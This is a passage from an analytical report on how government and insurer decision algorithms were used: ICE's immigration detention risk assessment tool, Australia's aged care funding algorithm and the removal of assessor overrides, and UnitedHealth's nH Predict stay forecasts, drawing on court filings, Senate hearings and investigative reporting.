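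### From points to a recommendation

The tool applies fixed rules in a set order. An officer first records any special vulnerability, such as a serious illness. The software then checks whether the law requires detention, as it does after certain convictions, and if so recommends it whatever the person's risk scores. For most other people, the recommendation depends on points for danger, based mainly on criminal records, and points for flight risk, based mainly on an interview.

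Suppose ICE arrests a driver who has just been charged with driving without a licence and was convicted of the same offence two years earlier. Under the original rules, each offence adds two points, so the driver's danger score is four, the highest score that counts as low. For flight risk, the driver lives with family (−1), has been at the same address for over six months (−1), has a child who is a US citizen (−2) and holds valid government identification (−1). The total of −5 just qualifies as low.

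The table shows how the original rules and the February 2015 revision combined the two ratings. Bond is money a person pays to leave detention while their case continues.

| | Low danger | Medium danger | High danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low flight risk** | Release in both versions | Supervisor decides in both versions | 2013: detain, with bond; 2015: detain, no bond |
| **Medium flight risk** | Supervisor decides in both versions | 2013: supervisor decides; 2015: detain, no bond | 2013: detain, with bond; 2015: detain, no bond |
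| **High flight risk** | 2013: detain, with bond; 2015: supervisor decides | 2013: detain, with bond; 2015: detain, no bond | 2013: detain, with bond; 2015: detain, no bond |

The supervisor made the final decision and could override the recommendation, but had to write down a reason for doing so. If the result was "supervisor to determine", the supervisor had no recommendation to override and so did not have to give a reason.

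Some of the points had little to do with danger. Drunk driving was officially a low-severity offence worth two points, but a special rule raised it to seven when the tool recommended whether to detain someone. When the tool set the same person's security level inside the detention centre, it used the ordinary severity rating. Evans and Koulish also found no sign that ICE had ever adjusted the scores to reflect who absconded or committed crimes after release.

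The tool seldom recommended release even at the beginning. In early 2013 it recommended release in 0.8% of cases, detention with bond in 33%, and detention without bond in 47%, and it left the other 20% to the supervisor. Supervisors released 10% of people without bond, far more than the tool had recommended. But they also denied bond to many people the tool had classed as eligible, and detained 76% of people without bond.

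### Two revisions under Obama

In early 2013 supervisors were overriding a quarter of the tool's recommendations. Drunk driving arrests were one of the main reasons, because some field offices detained everyone who had one while others set a standard bond of $25,000. In January 2014 ICE changed the scoring to match the decisions staff were already making, rather than asking field offices to follow the tool, and told them to expect fewer overrides.

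ICE also lowered the threshold for medium danger from five points to four, and for high danger from 12 to nine, much as Dutch officials lowered the threshold of doubt for stopping a benefit. The driver's four points now meant medium danger, so the recommendation changed from release to "supervisor to determine". Other changes favoured release. Family ties counted for more, and for the next year the tool recommended release for people rated as low danger and medium flight risk.

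In February 2015 the department's internal watchdog, the DHS Office of Inspector General (2015), judged the tool slow, costly and "not effective in determining which aliens to release or under what conditions". ICE revised it again that month, but the aim was to fit President Obama's new enforcement priorities. Entering the country without authorisation after 1 January 2014 now added 14 points to a person's flight-risk score, and nine points were enough for a high rating. The revision also removed the deduction for having a lawyer and the points for a history of absconding. For many people, the flight-risk rating now mainly reflected when they had arrived.

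The tool also stopped recommending bond. But the same revision cut minor traffic offences to zero points, so the tool again recommended release if the driver had entered the country before 2014. Not all the revisions made the tool harsher, but ICE had moved it away from measuring risk before Donald Trump took office.

### The end of the release recommendation

In January 2017 Trump signed an executive order to end "catch and release", the practice of freeing immigrants while their cases continued. To carry out the order, ICE announced more detention space and told officers in a memo to work to detain people until their cases were decided. In June, ICE changed the tool so that it could recommend only detention or referral to a supervisor, according to *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025). ICE also altered the flight-risk scores and cut referrals by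 two-thirds, so the tool recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten.

Reuters brought the change to wide public attention in June 2018. The complaint in *New York Civil Liberties Union v. United States Immigration and Customs Enforcement* quotes a passage in which an ICE spokesman confirmed the removal and said staff could still override the tool. Defense One (2018) reported DHS's explanation that it had "removed the system recommendation of 'release'" to bring ICE's procedures into line with the executive order. This is a serious argument, because voters had elected a president who promised more detention, immigration law gives the government wide discretion, and officials still made the final decision.

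But before June 2017, a supervisor had to explain a decision to detain the driver, whereas after the change, a supervisor had to explain a decision to release the driver against a detention recommendation. Hausman found that officers had overridden well over half of release recommendations but almost no detention recommendations.

To measure the effect, Hausman compared decisions made shortly before and after 5 June. The people ICE arrested in the two periods were probably similar, so a sudden change in decisions most likely came from the software. The share of people ICE released, with or without bond, fell from around 10% to around 5%. Officers overrode detention recommendations only slightly more often than before, and supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who wanted to release someone.

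The sudden drop in June is the best evidence that the tool itself mattered, because an order signed in January cannot easily explain it. It does not show which of the June changes caused the drop. The tool had rarely recommended release in its first months, so losing that recommendation may have mattered less than losing referrals, which had let supervisors release people without giving a reason. Hausman could not separate the effects of the new recommendations from those of the new flight-risk scores, and had no data on race or nationality.

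Reuters also reported that detention of people with no criminal history had tripled, but this is weaker evidence about the tool because ICE was arresting more of them.

### The New York lawsuit

In February 2020 two detained men, Jose Velesaca and Abraham Uzategui, sued ICE's New York office for refusing to release almost everyone it detained. Hausman, then a doctoral student, analysed the office's records for them. Judge Hellerstein set out the results in *Velesaca v. Wolf* (also known as *Velesaca v. Decker*).

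| | January 2013 to 5 June 2017 | 6 June 2017 to September 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| **All cases** | | |
| Released without bond | 16% | Under 2% |
| Bond set | 13% | Under 0.1% |
| **Low danger and low flight risk** | | |
| Released without bond | 40% | 3% |
| Bond set | 7% | 1% |
| Detained without bond | 53% | 96% |

The bottom three rows are the most informative, though they cover only 874 people in the first period and 322 in the second. ICE went from detaining about half of the people its own tool rated as low risk to detaining nearly all of them.

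The figures do not isolate the effect of the software. The New York office released around 40% of the people it arrested in 2013 and 2014, with or without bond, but its average for the whole period up to June 2017 was about 29%, so the rate must have been falling before ICE removed the release recommendation. The later drop was also much steeper than the one Hausman found nationally, which suggests that the New York office had adopted a stricter policy of its own. ICE redefined "low risk" several times, so the two low-risk groups are not strictly comparable. The data also do not show how many people could pay the bond and go home, as Hausman noted in a court declaration published by the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU, 2020).

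ICE did not argue that a blanket refusal to release people would be lawful. It denied having such a policy and offered other explanations for the numbers:

- In fiscal year 2019, 2,108 of the office's 2,477 arrests involved people with criminal convictions or pending charges.
- More people across the country were missing their hearings after release.
- The tool was leaving more decisions to supervisors, and staff were departing from its recommendations more often.
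- Anyone ICE detained could ask an immigration judge for bond.

Judge Hellerstein answered that ICE had not shown any marked change around 2017 in the people it arrested, and that arrests of people without a criminal background had risen. More referrals and more overrides could not explain why so many more people were detained. A hearing weeks or months later did not make up for the time they had already spent in detention. He concluded that "the agency cannot credibly dispute that which its own data strongly shows".

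Uzategui, a plaintiff who had overstayed a visa and faced a petty theft charge, had still not had a bond hearing five weeks after his arrest. Velesaca, also a plaintiff, did get a hearing, but the judge refused him bond because of his two drunk-driving convictions. Some of the people ICE detained would have stayed in detention even after a proper individual review.

On 31 March 2020 Hellerstein barred the New York office from applying stricter release standards than it had used before 6 June 2017. Those earlier standards included the 2015 revision. In this preliminary ruling, he found that the plaintiffs would probably win their case, but he did not expressly order ICE to change the software. In a brief that December, NYCLU (2020) told the court that ICE was still using the 2017 version.

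### Political pressure and an unchanged name

Budget pressure cannot explain the change. Evans and Koulish put the cost of detention at $208 per person per night, or more than $3 billion a year, so every release would have saved money. Until 2017, Congress required ICE to maintain a minimum number of detention beds, which may have encouraged the agency to fill them, but the pressure behind the June change came from a president who wanted to look tough.

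ICE repurposed the tool by removing release from the recommendations it could make. Officers still asked dozens of questions, the software still calculated two risk ratings, and the result was still called a risk assessment. But even a person with the best possible rating on both scales could no longer be recommended for release. A written order to detain low-risk people would have had the same aim, but lawyers could have read and challenged it. ICE did not show the assessment to detained people, their lawyers or the immigration judges who reviewed its decisions. Evans and Koulish found that this secrecy had also hidden a mistake in the software, which treated violating a protection order as grounds for mandatory detention although Congress had not made it one.

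It is less clear that the tool was humane to begin with. ICE tied it to enforcement priorities from the outset, and in 2015 let those priorities displace much of the flight-risk score. Evans and Koulish argue that the tool produced unconstitutional detention even before 2017, but Hellerstein did not rule on that claim. The 2017 change is clearer. ICE removed the tool's option to recommend release, even though it had justified the tool as a way to tell who needed to be detained.

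### The tool since 2020

The office responsible for overseeing the tool had closed in January 2017, five months before the change, and ICE did not reassign the job. The inspector general reported this in June 2024. The inspector general also found that ICE had not carried out the assessment for 33% of the people it detained, and that nine of 25 field offices had completed fewer than three-quarters of the required assessments, according to HSToday's *ICE Risk Assessment Process Not Consistent Says OIG*.

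When staff did use the tool, they still almost always followed its recommendations. HSToday reported that in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, under President Biden, ICE released only 3% of the 339,478 people whom the tool recommended detaining. The inspector general was worried about these releases because 11,608 of the 11,754 people released had a high flight-risk rating. But that rating may have meant little, because if the 2015 rule on entry dates was still in force, anyone who had entered without authorisation in the previous eight years would have received it automatically.

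Little is publicly known about how ICE has used the tool in 2025 and 2026, and the main legal dispute is no longer about the tool. In May 2025, according to the ACLU of Northern California, ICE began re-arresting people it had earlier released as neither dangerous nor likely to flee. A federal judge later blocked the practice across the region covered by ICE's San Francisco office. In *Petitioner's Reply* (2025), a brief from that December, a woman whom ICE had released and then detained again disputed the agency's claim that the law required her detention. If ICE wins that argument, the law will not allow it to consider releasing people in her position on bond, so their risk scores will no longer matter.

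## Australia's aged care assessment algorithm

Since 1 November 2025, a program called the Integrated Assessment Tool has determined how much ongoing help an older person gets at home through Australia's aged care system. Assessors interview the person, enter the answers and have to accept the funding level the program calculates. ICE officers, by contrast, could reject the immigration tool's recommendation, though they seldom did.

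This case concerns rationing rather than enforcement. If the tool sets a frail person's level of support too low, they get fewer hours of nursing, physiotherapy or help with washing than they need, and no debt letter alerts them to the mistake. The dispute is ongoing, and most of the evidence so far consists of complaints, Senate testimony and internal government papers. None of it shows how often the tool sets the wrong level.

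### From the royal commission to a national trial

In February 2021 the Royal Commission into Aged Care Quality and Safety, a national public inquiry, recommended that the government merge its aged care programmes into one and replace two assessment services with a single process. The federal health department had begun building prototypes of a common assessment tool in 2020. In 2022 Flinders University oversaw a small trial in which assessors tried the tool on actors playing older people, according to *What are human assessors good for*, The Medical Republic's account of a Senate hearing.

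A three-month national trial began in April 2023 and produced 22,002 assessments of real people. Internal papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law show that it planned to use the data to design the new funding levels, estimate costs for the budget, and help with policy on the new programme more generally. Every government has to cost a programme before starting it, but here officials were drawing their measure of need and their forecast of spending from the same data.

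The new programme, Support at Home, began on 1 November 2025, together with a new Aged Care Act. It has eight ongoing funding levels, compared with four under the Home Care Packages it replaced.

### How answers become a funding level

An assessment can take up to three hours if someone has complex needs. About 24% take place by telephone, so the assessor cannot watch the person move around their home. If the answers call for it, the assessor uses one or more of 11 clinical instruments, including scales for incontinence and depression, a mobility test, and a cognitive test designed for Indigenous Australians. Researchers have checked that each instrument measures what it is supposed to measure, but those checks do not show that the formula combining the results is valid.

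The formula considers three things:

1. what the person is able to do;
2. how well the help they already have meets their needs;
3. "compounding factors" that make their care more complex than that of others with similar abilities and a similar amount of help.

If two men cannot shower alone but one has a daughter who helps him every morning, the tool may place them at different levels because they have the same ability but different unmet needs. The tool can also refer someone to a more basic programme or find them ineligible for ongoing help. A separate algorithm assigns each Support at Home client a priority category, which affects how soon they get a place.

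The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* describes the funding algorithm as rules-based. The Aged Care Rules 2025, which have legal force, set out how it treats ability and existing help. But in an October 2025 email, an official explained that the compounding factors work through regression equations, which the Rules do not contain. A regression equation multiplies each factor by a weight and adds the results. Statisticians normally estimate these weights from past data, but the program then keeps them fixed as it processes new cases.

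According to Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire*, the designers relied on experts to score how much support people would need based on their answers. The tool therefore standardises the judgements of an earlier group of experts, and an assessor who has met the person is not allowed to depart from them. The article also says that each of the 11 instruments has its own error rate and that these errors compound when the tool combines them. This is only partly right, because errors in separate measurements can also cancel out. More importantly, the article says that no studies show how well the combined assessment predicts the services people use or what happens to them.

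Assessors can also type notes, but the algorithm does not use them. Julia Atkinson, an assistant secretary in the department, told the Senate hearing that including them was "not practical". She said the notes helped assessors write a support plan, which explains what services a person can use and how to arrange them. Assessors in the trials had told the department that they valued the notes. A circumstance that fits none of the tool's set answers therefore cannot change how much funding someone receives, though it can influence how they spend it.

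### How assessors lost the override

Assessors could override the tool in the 2022 trial, but the department had not decided how much power they would keep. The department hired the consultancy Taylor Fry to review the data from the 2023 trial. Taylor Fry understood that the department would test the model substantially, and that the results would help determine how much final responsibility for funding decisions would stay with a person.

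Its approval depended on that understanding. Taylor Fry mainly judged whether the data was good enough to build a system that would run alongside funding assessments in 2024–25 without determining funding. It called the possibility that a human would still make the final decision "an important consideration in our review and limitation of our opinion". It treated the question of whether the system was good enough to work without a human decision-maker as "out of scope". It also noted that fewer than 3% of participants had completed the incontinence and depression scales, probably because most did not need them, and that assessors had rarely used the cognitive tests in the first half of the trial. It urged the department to validate the data further before acting on its advice.

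Officials told the Senate hearing on 1 April 2026 (Parliament of Australia, *Public Hearings*) that the government decided in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget to remove the override. Greg Pugh, a senior official in the department, said the decision was "made by government" but did not name anyone. The timing is weak evidence that the aim was to save money, because governments settle the design of most large programmes in the budget process. It does show that ministers made the decision well over a year before assessors felt its effect.

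The new Act requires officials to set funding levels according to the criteria in the Rules. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing concluded that officials therefore could not set a different level. On 31 October 2025, the day before the programme began, it told assessors in a revised manual that they "should not use the override function" to change someone's ongoing home support, for example from level 3 to level 4. The override button stayed in the software because assessors could still use it to recommend residential care or certain short-term services, such as end-of-life care.

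The department told the organisations that employ assessors that it would monitor overrides "as part of our contract management activities". Those organisations share five-year contracts worth A$1.5 billion. The department promised to be supportive while everyone adjusted, but the monitoring gave the organisations a reason to discourage overrides in order to protect their contracts.

Officials also prepared answers to awkward questions. One question, which began "We are removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement", was how anyone could know that the algorithm would get the result right. In their suggested answer, officials cited the 22,000 trial assessments, the 11 validated instruments and the department's plans to monitor the results. Taylor Fry had reviewed the same trial data on the basis that a person might still make the final decision. In another answer, officials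 confirmed that assessors could not override the result for Indigenous Australians either, although they could use culturally appropriate instruments.

This arrangement appears to be lawful, unlike Robodebt, which broke the law. The government says the Rules bind assessors, but it wrote those Rules itself. It could therefore make its policy look compulsory without the court victories that the Dutch tax authority needed.

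Legally, the decision-maker is still a person, called the assessment delegate. At the hearing, Senator David Pocock asked what the delegate was for if they could not change the result. Atkinson answered that the delegate decides to run the algorithm and confirms that the information represents the older person accurately. Confirming the information is a real check, since a wrong answer can produce a wrong level. But when every answer is correct and the level is still unsuitable, the delegate, a screen-level official in Bovens and Zouridis's terms, can no longer reject it.

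### Complaints and the missing error rate

By mid-April 2026, families, assessors and advocacy groups had made hundreds of complaints about the tool, according to HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026). Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* reported that Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, had more than 150 examples of incorrect results. Providers earn more when clients have more funding, but they also see clients regularly and may notice when a client's funding level is too low.

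Some of the strongest complaints concern motor neurone disease, which progressively paralyses people. In MND Australia's *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026), the charity's head, Clare Sullivan, called the system "not just flawed" but harmful to people with the disease. One plausible reason is that the result is based on what people can do and what help they have at the time of the assessment, and someone who is deteriorating quickly may need far more help within months. An experienced assessor would expect this and might once have chosen a higher level of support.

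In the Change.org petition *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, someone whose partner has a brain tumour says a reassessment moved the partner from level 3 of the old four levels to level 3 of the new eight, which the petitioner calls "a fraction of the support". The couple expected to give up the physiotherapy that helped the partner keep walking. Nobody outside the family has confirmed the details, and the case may not be typical. People already on Home Care Packages did not need a new assessment when the programmes changed, so a drop like this would affect only those reassessed later.

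In July 2026, the *Submission to the Support at Home Program Senate inquiry* by the Inspector-General of Aged Care, an independent official who monitors the system, argued that several features of the programme were "all too often" hastening people's decline and their entry into residential care or hospital. These features included the assessment tool, client fees, higher service prices and over-reliance on hardship procedures, so it is hard to know how much of the harm comes from the tool. For example, someone who gives up showers because they cannot afford their share of the cost may have had a suitable funding level.

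A person has 28 days to ask the department for an internal review. By the April hearing, the department had registered around 800 requests since 1 November and decided 181 of them. It changed the original decision in 24 of those 181 cases (13%).

That 13% is not the tool's error rate. Assessors completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25. At that pace, about 83,000 people would have had assessments in the five months before the hearing, and only about 1% asked for a review. People who are ill, isolated or unaware of their rights are less likely to ask, and people have little reason to challenge a funding level that is too high. The department may also have decided the simplest cases first. The figures also don't separate funding levels from other decisions that assessment organisations make.

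A reviewer who has to apply the same Rules can correct a wrong answer in a person's file but presumably cannot replace a level that the algorithm calculated properly, even if that level is too low. Suppose the tool assesses 10,000 people and sets 1,000 levels too low. If 150 people ask for a review and 20 of their files contain a wrong answer, reviewers change 13% of the decisions they review. If the tool had set 3,000 levels too low, but the same 150 people had asked and the same 20 files had contained a wrong answer, reviewers would still change 13%, although the tool would be wrong three times as often.

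To estimate the real rate, researchers would need clinicians to reassess a random sample of people without knowing the tool's result. They would also have to decide how to handle disagreements among the clinicians. Overrides could have provided evidence that was easier to collect, because each one marks a case in which a trained person thought the algorithm was wrong. The government lost most of that information when it removed the power to override. At the hearing, officials could not say how many times delegates had challenged a result.

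### The case for consistency

The government says it removed the override because assessors' discretion had made the old system unfair. Pugh told senators that people with similar clinical needs had received "vastly different outcomes", depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, roughly 20–25% of the home care packages that assessors approved were at the highest of the four levels, but the share was as high as 60% in some parts of the country. Pugh also said that the old programme had accumulated A$4 billion in unspent funds, which he took as a sign that some people had received more than they needed.

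The department adds that money for aged care is limited and that a standard method shares it out more fairly. This argument deserves more attention than critics usually give it. An assessor meets a person who may be frightened or in pain, but not the people who will wait longer if that person gets a higher level, so an assessor acting out of kindness can treat those people unfairly. In October 2025 about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment, and the average wait outside hospitals was 53.5 days. Confident people with articulate families are also likely to benefit most when persuading the assessor can lead to a higher level.

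The regional figures are good evidence that discretion caused unequal treatment, though sicker populations or small numbers may explain part of the gap. The A$4 billion is weaker evidence, because people may leave money unspent when they don't need it, are saving it for an emergency, or cannot find anyone to provide the care. The Senate Community Affairs References Committee's *Support at Home Program* inquiry was asked to examine "thin markets", including those affected by remoteness, where someone could have a large balance and still be unable to find help with washing.

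Consistency also differs from accuracy. Suppose three people have the same needs but different assessors, and level 5 would be right for each of them.

| | First person | Second person | Third person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessors use their own judgement | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
| Algorithm takes account of all their needs | Level 5 | Level 5 | Level 5 |
| Algorithm misses one of their needs | Level 4 | Level 4 | Level 4 |

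The government's evidence shows that the situation in the top row was a real problem, but not whether the new system resembles the middle row or the bottom one. An algorithm that overlooks a need treats everyone who has it equally badly, so one that misses the needs typical of a particular disease will disadvantage almost everybody with that disease.

Removing the override may not produce much consistency. Assessors still choose the answers, and the department emphasises that they use clinical judgement to do so. An assessor who thinks a level is too low could record slightly worse mobility and run the calculation again. There is no evidence that Australian assessors do this, though Ontario's caseworkers reportedly did something similar. This would be worse than an override because the assessor would leave no written reason to check.

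The government could also have kept the override but required a written reason or a second assessor's approval for any change. It could have published how often each organisation departed from the tool and investigated the outliers. The regional figures support tighter control of discretion, but they do not show that abolishing the override was necessary.

### The Ombudsman and the Senate

In April 2026, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, whom officials had misled during Robodebt, began investigating complaints about the tool. The commissioners for human rights and age discrimination called human oversight, transparency and review essential in the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026). Others objected that the Ombudsman planned to examine the complaints but not the algorithm itself. MND Australia warned that this could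 miss the central issue.

The report appeared on 26 October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the Ombudsman found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. Assessors could not change a result even when they judged it clinically inappropriate, and public information did not adequately explain how answers led to results. The department had also not complied with two of the Robodebt Royal Commission's recommendations on automated decisions.

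The Ombudsman did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how often they were wrong. The findings are therefore strong evidence that people lacked an adequate explanation and a remedy, but they do not show how many people needed a remedy. The critics who had asked for an examination of the algorithm were partly right about what the inquiry would leave out.

The department defended its preparation by pointing to the 2023 trial and the 200,000 assessments from 2024–25, which it had used to adjust the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. Aged Care Guide goes further, citing evidence at a Senate hearing that the department never trialled the algorithm before it launched the programme. These accounts may be compatible, since the department tested the questions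 thoroughly and used the answers to improve the formula, but apparently did not test the final version with its decisions binding. Assessors could still override decisions in 2024–25, so that year's assessments could not show what would happen without that power.

The Ombudsman recommended changing the law so that delegates could substitute their own decision if the algorithm's result was clinically inappropriate or against the older person's interests. The department only "noted" the recommendation and referred to a narrower procedure for escalating complex cases.

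The Senate had already voted for a similar change. Anne Ruston, the opposition's health spokesperson, introduced a bill in June 2026 to restore the override, and the Senate passed it on 2 July. The bill would also require the department to explain in each decision notice how it had used the tool. The conservative Coalition, the Greens and Pocock, an independent, co-sponsored it. The Australian Greens claimed in *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026) that the algorithm consistently underestimated people's needs, but no published study establishes this.

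According to Aged Care Insite, the bill would let assessors overturn a result if they believed the tool had underestimated someone's needs or priority. An override that can only raise results would increase spending unless the government reduced the standard levels to compensate. It would also not correct the excessive packages that Pugh described. The government could reasonably object to the bill on these grounds, but not to an override that could also lower results. The bill still needed the approval of the House of Representatives, where the governing Labor Party has a majority, and it had not changed the law by the time the Ombudsman reported.

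In November 2026 the Senate committee that had held the April hearing also recommended that clinicians be able to overrule the algorithms and that the government review how much older people pay towards their care, according to Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026).

The government has offered two concessions. It expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027, and it has announced an independent review of how the tool sets funding levels and priorities, with a report due in the first half of 2027. The new route could help people with rare or fast-moving conditions. But it is designed for exceptional cases, and nobody has established that unsuitable results are exceptional. If they are common, the route will either develop a long queue of its own or turn most people away.

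### Open and hidden rationing

Support at Home would have to ration care even with a perfect algorithm, because the government limits what it spends. In the Parliament of Australia's *Aged care service delivery*, an earlier Senate committee counted more than 200,000 people waiting for a package or an assessment. The committee asked the government to add places urgently and work towards ending the rationing of packages.

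A waiting list rations care harshly but fairly openly. The Change.org petition cites a finding by the television programme Four Corners that more than 4,800 people died in 2024–25 while waiting for care that assessors had already said they needed. Not all of them died because of the wait, and these deaths came before the override was removed. But the government had recorded what these people needed, so journalists could count them and senators could demand more money.

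The government could make the same shortage much harder to see by changing the assessment. Suppose 100 people each need care costing A$40,000 a year, and the budget is A$3 million.

| | Waiting list | Openly reduced funding | Lower assessed need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need the government records per person | A$40,000 | A$40,000 | A$30,000 |
| People who receive funding | 75 | 100 | 100 |
| Funding for each of them | A$40,000 | A$30,000 | A$30,000 |
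| Shortfall on record | A$1 million | A$1 million | None |

People receive the same amount in the last two columns. If the government openly reduces funding, they know that it has given them three-quarters of what they need, and voters can decide whether that is acceptable. If the government instead lowers the assessed need, it tells people that they need less, and the A$1 million shortfall no longer appears in the records. An assessor with an override could expose the shortfall by recording that someone needed more, but without an override the shortage can look like a clinical finding.

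Published rules help distinguish the two, but only if outsiders can follow them through to the result. The official who wrote about the regression equations in October 2025 said that independent experts could examine the algorithm because it was "not a black box model". A year later the Ombudsman called the tool a "technological black box". Both descriptions were fair, since the department could inspect every equation but the public could not. On 6 October 2026, shortly before the Ombudsman's report, the department published information about the funding algorithm. The Ombudsman welcomed this but said it was not yet clear whether experts could use the information to reproduce people's results.

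Even a complete formula would not explain why the designers chose its weights. They might have matched the weights to the care that experts thought people needed, or adjusted them until the total cost fitted the budget. Open Forum suggests that the algorithm may give systematically less care than experts would, particularly to people with cognitive, safety or complex care needs. If so, the cause could be hidden rationing or a design mistake. No released document shows officials lowering the levels to save money.

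The evidence that the government repurposed the tool is mixed. It made assessors accept a result they could previously overrule, without the kind of validation that Taylor Fry had said was outside its review. But the department had always intended the tool to help allocate funding, and ministers have said openly that they want uniform decisions. To show that the government also turned a measure of need into a means of controlling spending, the independent review would have to examine how officials set the weights and whether they changed them after seeing the cost.

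## nH Predict: a care planning tool and insurance denials in the United States

nH Predict is a computer program that forecasts how long a patient will stay in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. Patients and their families accuse its owner, UnitedHealth Group, the largest health insurer in the United States, of using the forecasts as dates on which to stop paying. The company denies it. UnitedHealth's staff never formally lost the power to depart from the program's figure, as Australia's aged care assessors did, but the accusation is that performance targets had much the same effect.

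No court has ruled on whether this is true. The public evidence comes from journalists who obtained internal documents, a Senate inquiry, and both sides' filings in a lawsuit.

### A planning tool and a fixed payment per member

naviHealth, the company that developed nH Predict, manages care after hospital for several insurers. It began working for UnitedHealth's Medicare plans in July 2019, and UnitedHealth bought it in May 2020. According to KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care*, the program searches millions of medical records for patients of similar age, with similar diagnoses and existing illnesses. It then uses what happened to them to anticipate what care a new patient will need and for how long.

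Besides length of stay, UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) lists the program's forecasts of how much the patient is likely to improve, how much therapy they will get, what help they will need at home, and how likely they are to go back to hospital. These forecasts are useful for planning. If a woman with a broken hip will probably go home in about 18 days and need help with bathing, a nurse can order a shower seat and find a home carer well before she leaves.

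A forecast based on past stays does not measure need. Some earlier patients left because they had recovered, and others because their insurer stopped paying. Some may have stayed longer than they needed because the facility earned money for every extra day.

The way the government pays private insurers gives them a reason to prefer short stays in nursing facilities. Medicare is federal health insurance for people over 65 and some younger disabled people. In traditional Medicare, the government pays for covered services as patients use them. In Medicare Advantage, it pays a private insurer a fixed sum for each member, adjusted for the member's health, and the insurer pays for the care. The sum does not rise if a member spends another week in a nursing facility, so the insurer bears the cost of that week.

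UnitedHealth points out that Congress set up Medicare Advantage partly because private plans were better placed to control costs, and that the government expects these plans to check whether care is necessary. This is a fair point, since an unnecessary week in a nursing facility wastes money and does the patient no good. But the legal test for coverage concerns the individual patient, not how long similar patients stayed. Medicare covers the stay if, among other things, the person needs skilled nursing or rehabilitation every day and can in practice get it only as an inpatient in such a facility.

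### How an average becomes a limit

Suppose ten similar patients enter a nursing facility, and the program forecasts an 18-day stay for each. The table shows how long they actually need to stay and what happens if the insurer stops paying after day 18.

| Patients | Days needed | Days paid for | Days lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven patients | 8, 10, 12, 14, 15, 16 and 18 | All | 0 |
| Eighth patient | 22 | 18 | 4 |
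| Ninth patient | 30 | 18 | 12 |
| Tenth patient | 35 | 18 | 17 |
| All ten | 180 | 147 | 33 |

The ten patients need 180 days in total, so the forecast is exactly right on average. But under the limit, the three who recover most slowly lose 33 days of care. If a day costs $500, the insurer saves $16,500. It still saves money when other patients leave early, but no longer pays for the long stays that would have offset those savings.

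The limit could also get shorter over time. When payment stops at day 18, the average paid stay falls to 14.7 days. If the developers later added these shortened stays to the program's records, it would forecast about 15 days for the next ten patients, and a limit set there would also end payment too early for people who need 16 or 18 days. There is no public evidence that this happened with nH Predict, but it is a risk for any system trained on stays that its own forecasts have shortened.

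The accusation against UnitedHealth has five steps:

1. nH Predict forecasts how long a patient will stay.
2. A member of staff schedules a review of the patient's coverage to match the forecast.
3. Managers judge staff by how closely stays match the forecasts.
4. At the review, the insurer decides that the patient no longer qualifies and stops paying.
5. The patient has to appeal, pay privately or leave.

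### The evidence from STAT and the company's denial

Ross and Herman, reporters at the health news outlet STAT, published their first investigation of nH Predict in March 2023. It begins with Frances Walter, an 85-year-old woman in Wisconsin with a shattered shoulder. The program estimated that she would be ready to leave her nursing home in 16.6 days. On the 17th day her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying, although she was in severe pain and could not dress herself. More than a year later, a federal judge ruled that the insurer owed her for over three weeks of care. Security Health Plan had hired naviHealth but was not part of UnitedHealth, so any misuse of the forecasts was not limited to one insurer.

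A single match could be a coincidence, since a reasonable forecast often falls close to the day a patient is ready to leave. STAT's evidence about instructions to staff is stronger. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT’s Denied by AI series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024) says the reporters reviewed internal communications and interviewed five former employees. They found that naviHealth had told its care coordinators to time their reviews so that patients could leave on the exact date the algorithm projected.

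STAT also found that naviHealth's goal for 2023 was to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the projected days, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026), by a former insurance executive who now criticises the industry. Staff who missed the target risked discipline.

For a patient with an 18-day forecast, a 1% margin is a little over four hours. Even if the target applied to the average stay of 100 patients whose needs varied as much as those in the table, a coordinator would miss it by chance about five times out of six, assuming a perfect forecast and no interference. A coordinator could meet the target reliably only by influencing when people left.

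naviHealth told STAT that "the NaviHealth predict tool is not used to make coverage determinations", according to a copy of the article in the AI Incident Database. It called the program a guide to the help a patient might need. In its 2026 memorandum, UnitedHealth Group gives a fuller account. About 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and other clinicians, can approve a stay but cannot refuse one. They pass doubtful cases to about 122 doctors, who apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict. The company acknowledges that coordinators use the program to help set the dates of reviews, but says that they make the final choice of date using their clinical judgement.

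The two accounts therefore agree that the forecast influences when the insurer reviews whether a patient still qualifies. A doctor could sign every refusal even if nH Predict largely determined when each review took place. An early review does little harm if the doctor often extends the stay because the patient needs more time. But if the doctor nearly always agrees that the stay should end on the forecast date, then regardless of who signs the decision, the forecast works as a limit on the stay.

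Outsiders could test this by comparing when payment ended for patients with the same forecast. The dates would vary widely, as recovery times do, if doctors were judging each person's condition, but would cluster around the forecast if doctors were following it. STAT's reporting gives good reason to suspect clustering, but the target and the instruction to staff it describes do not show how often care ended too soon.

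### What the Senate's denial figures can show

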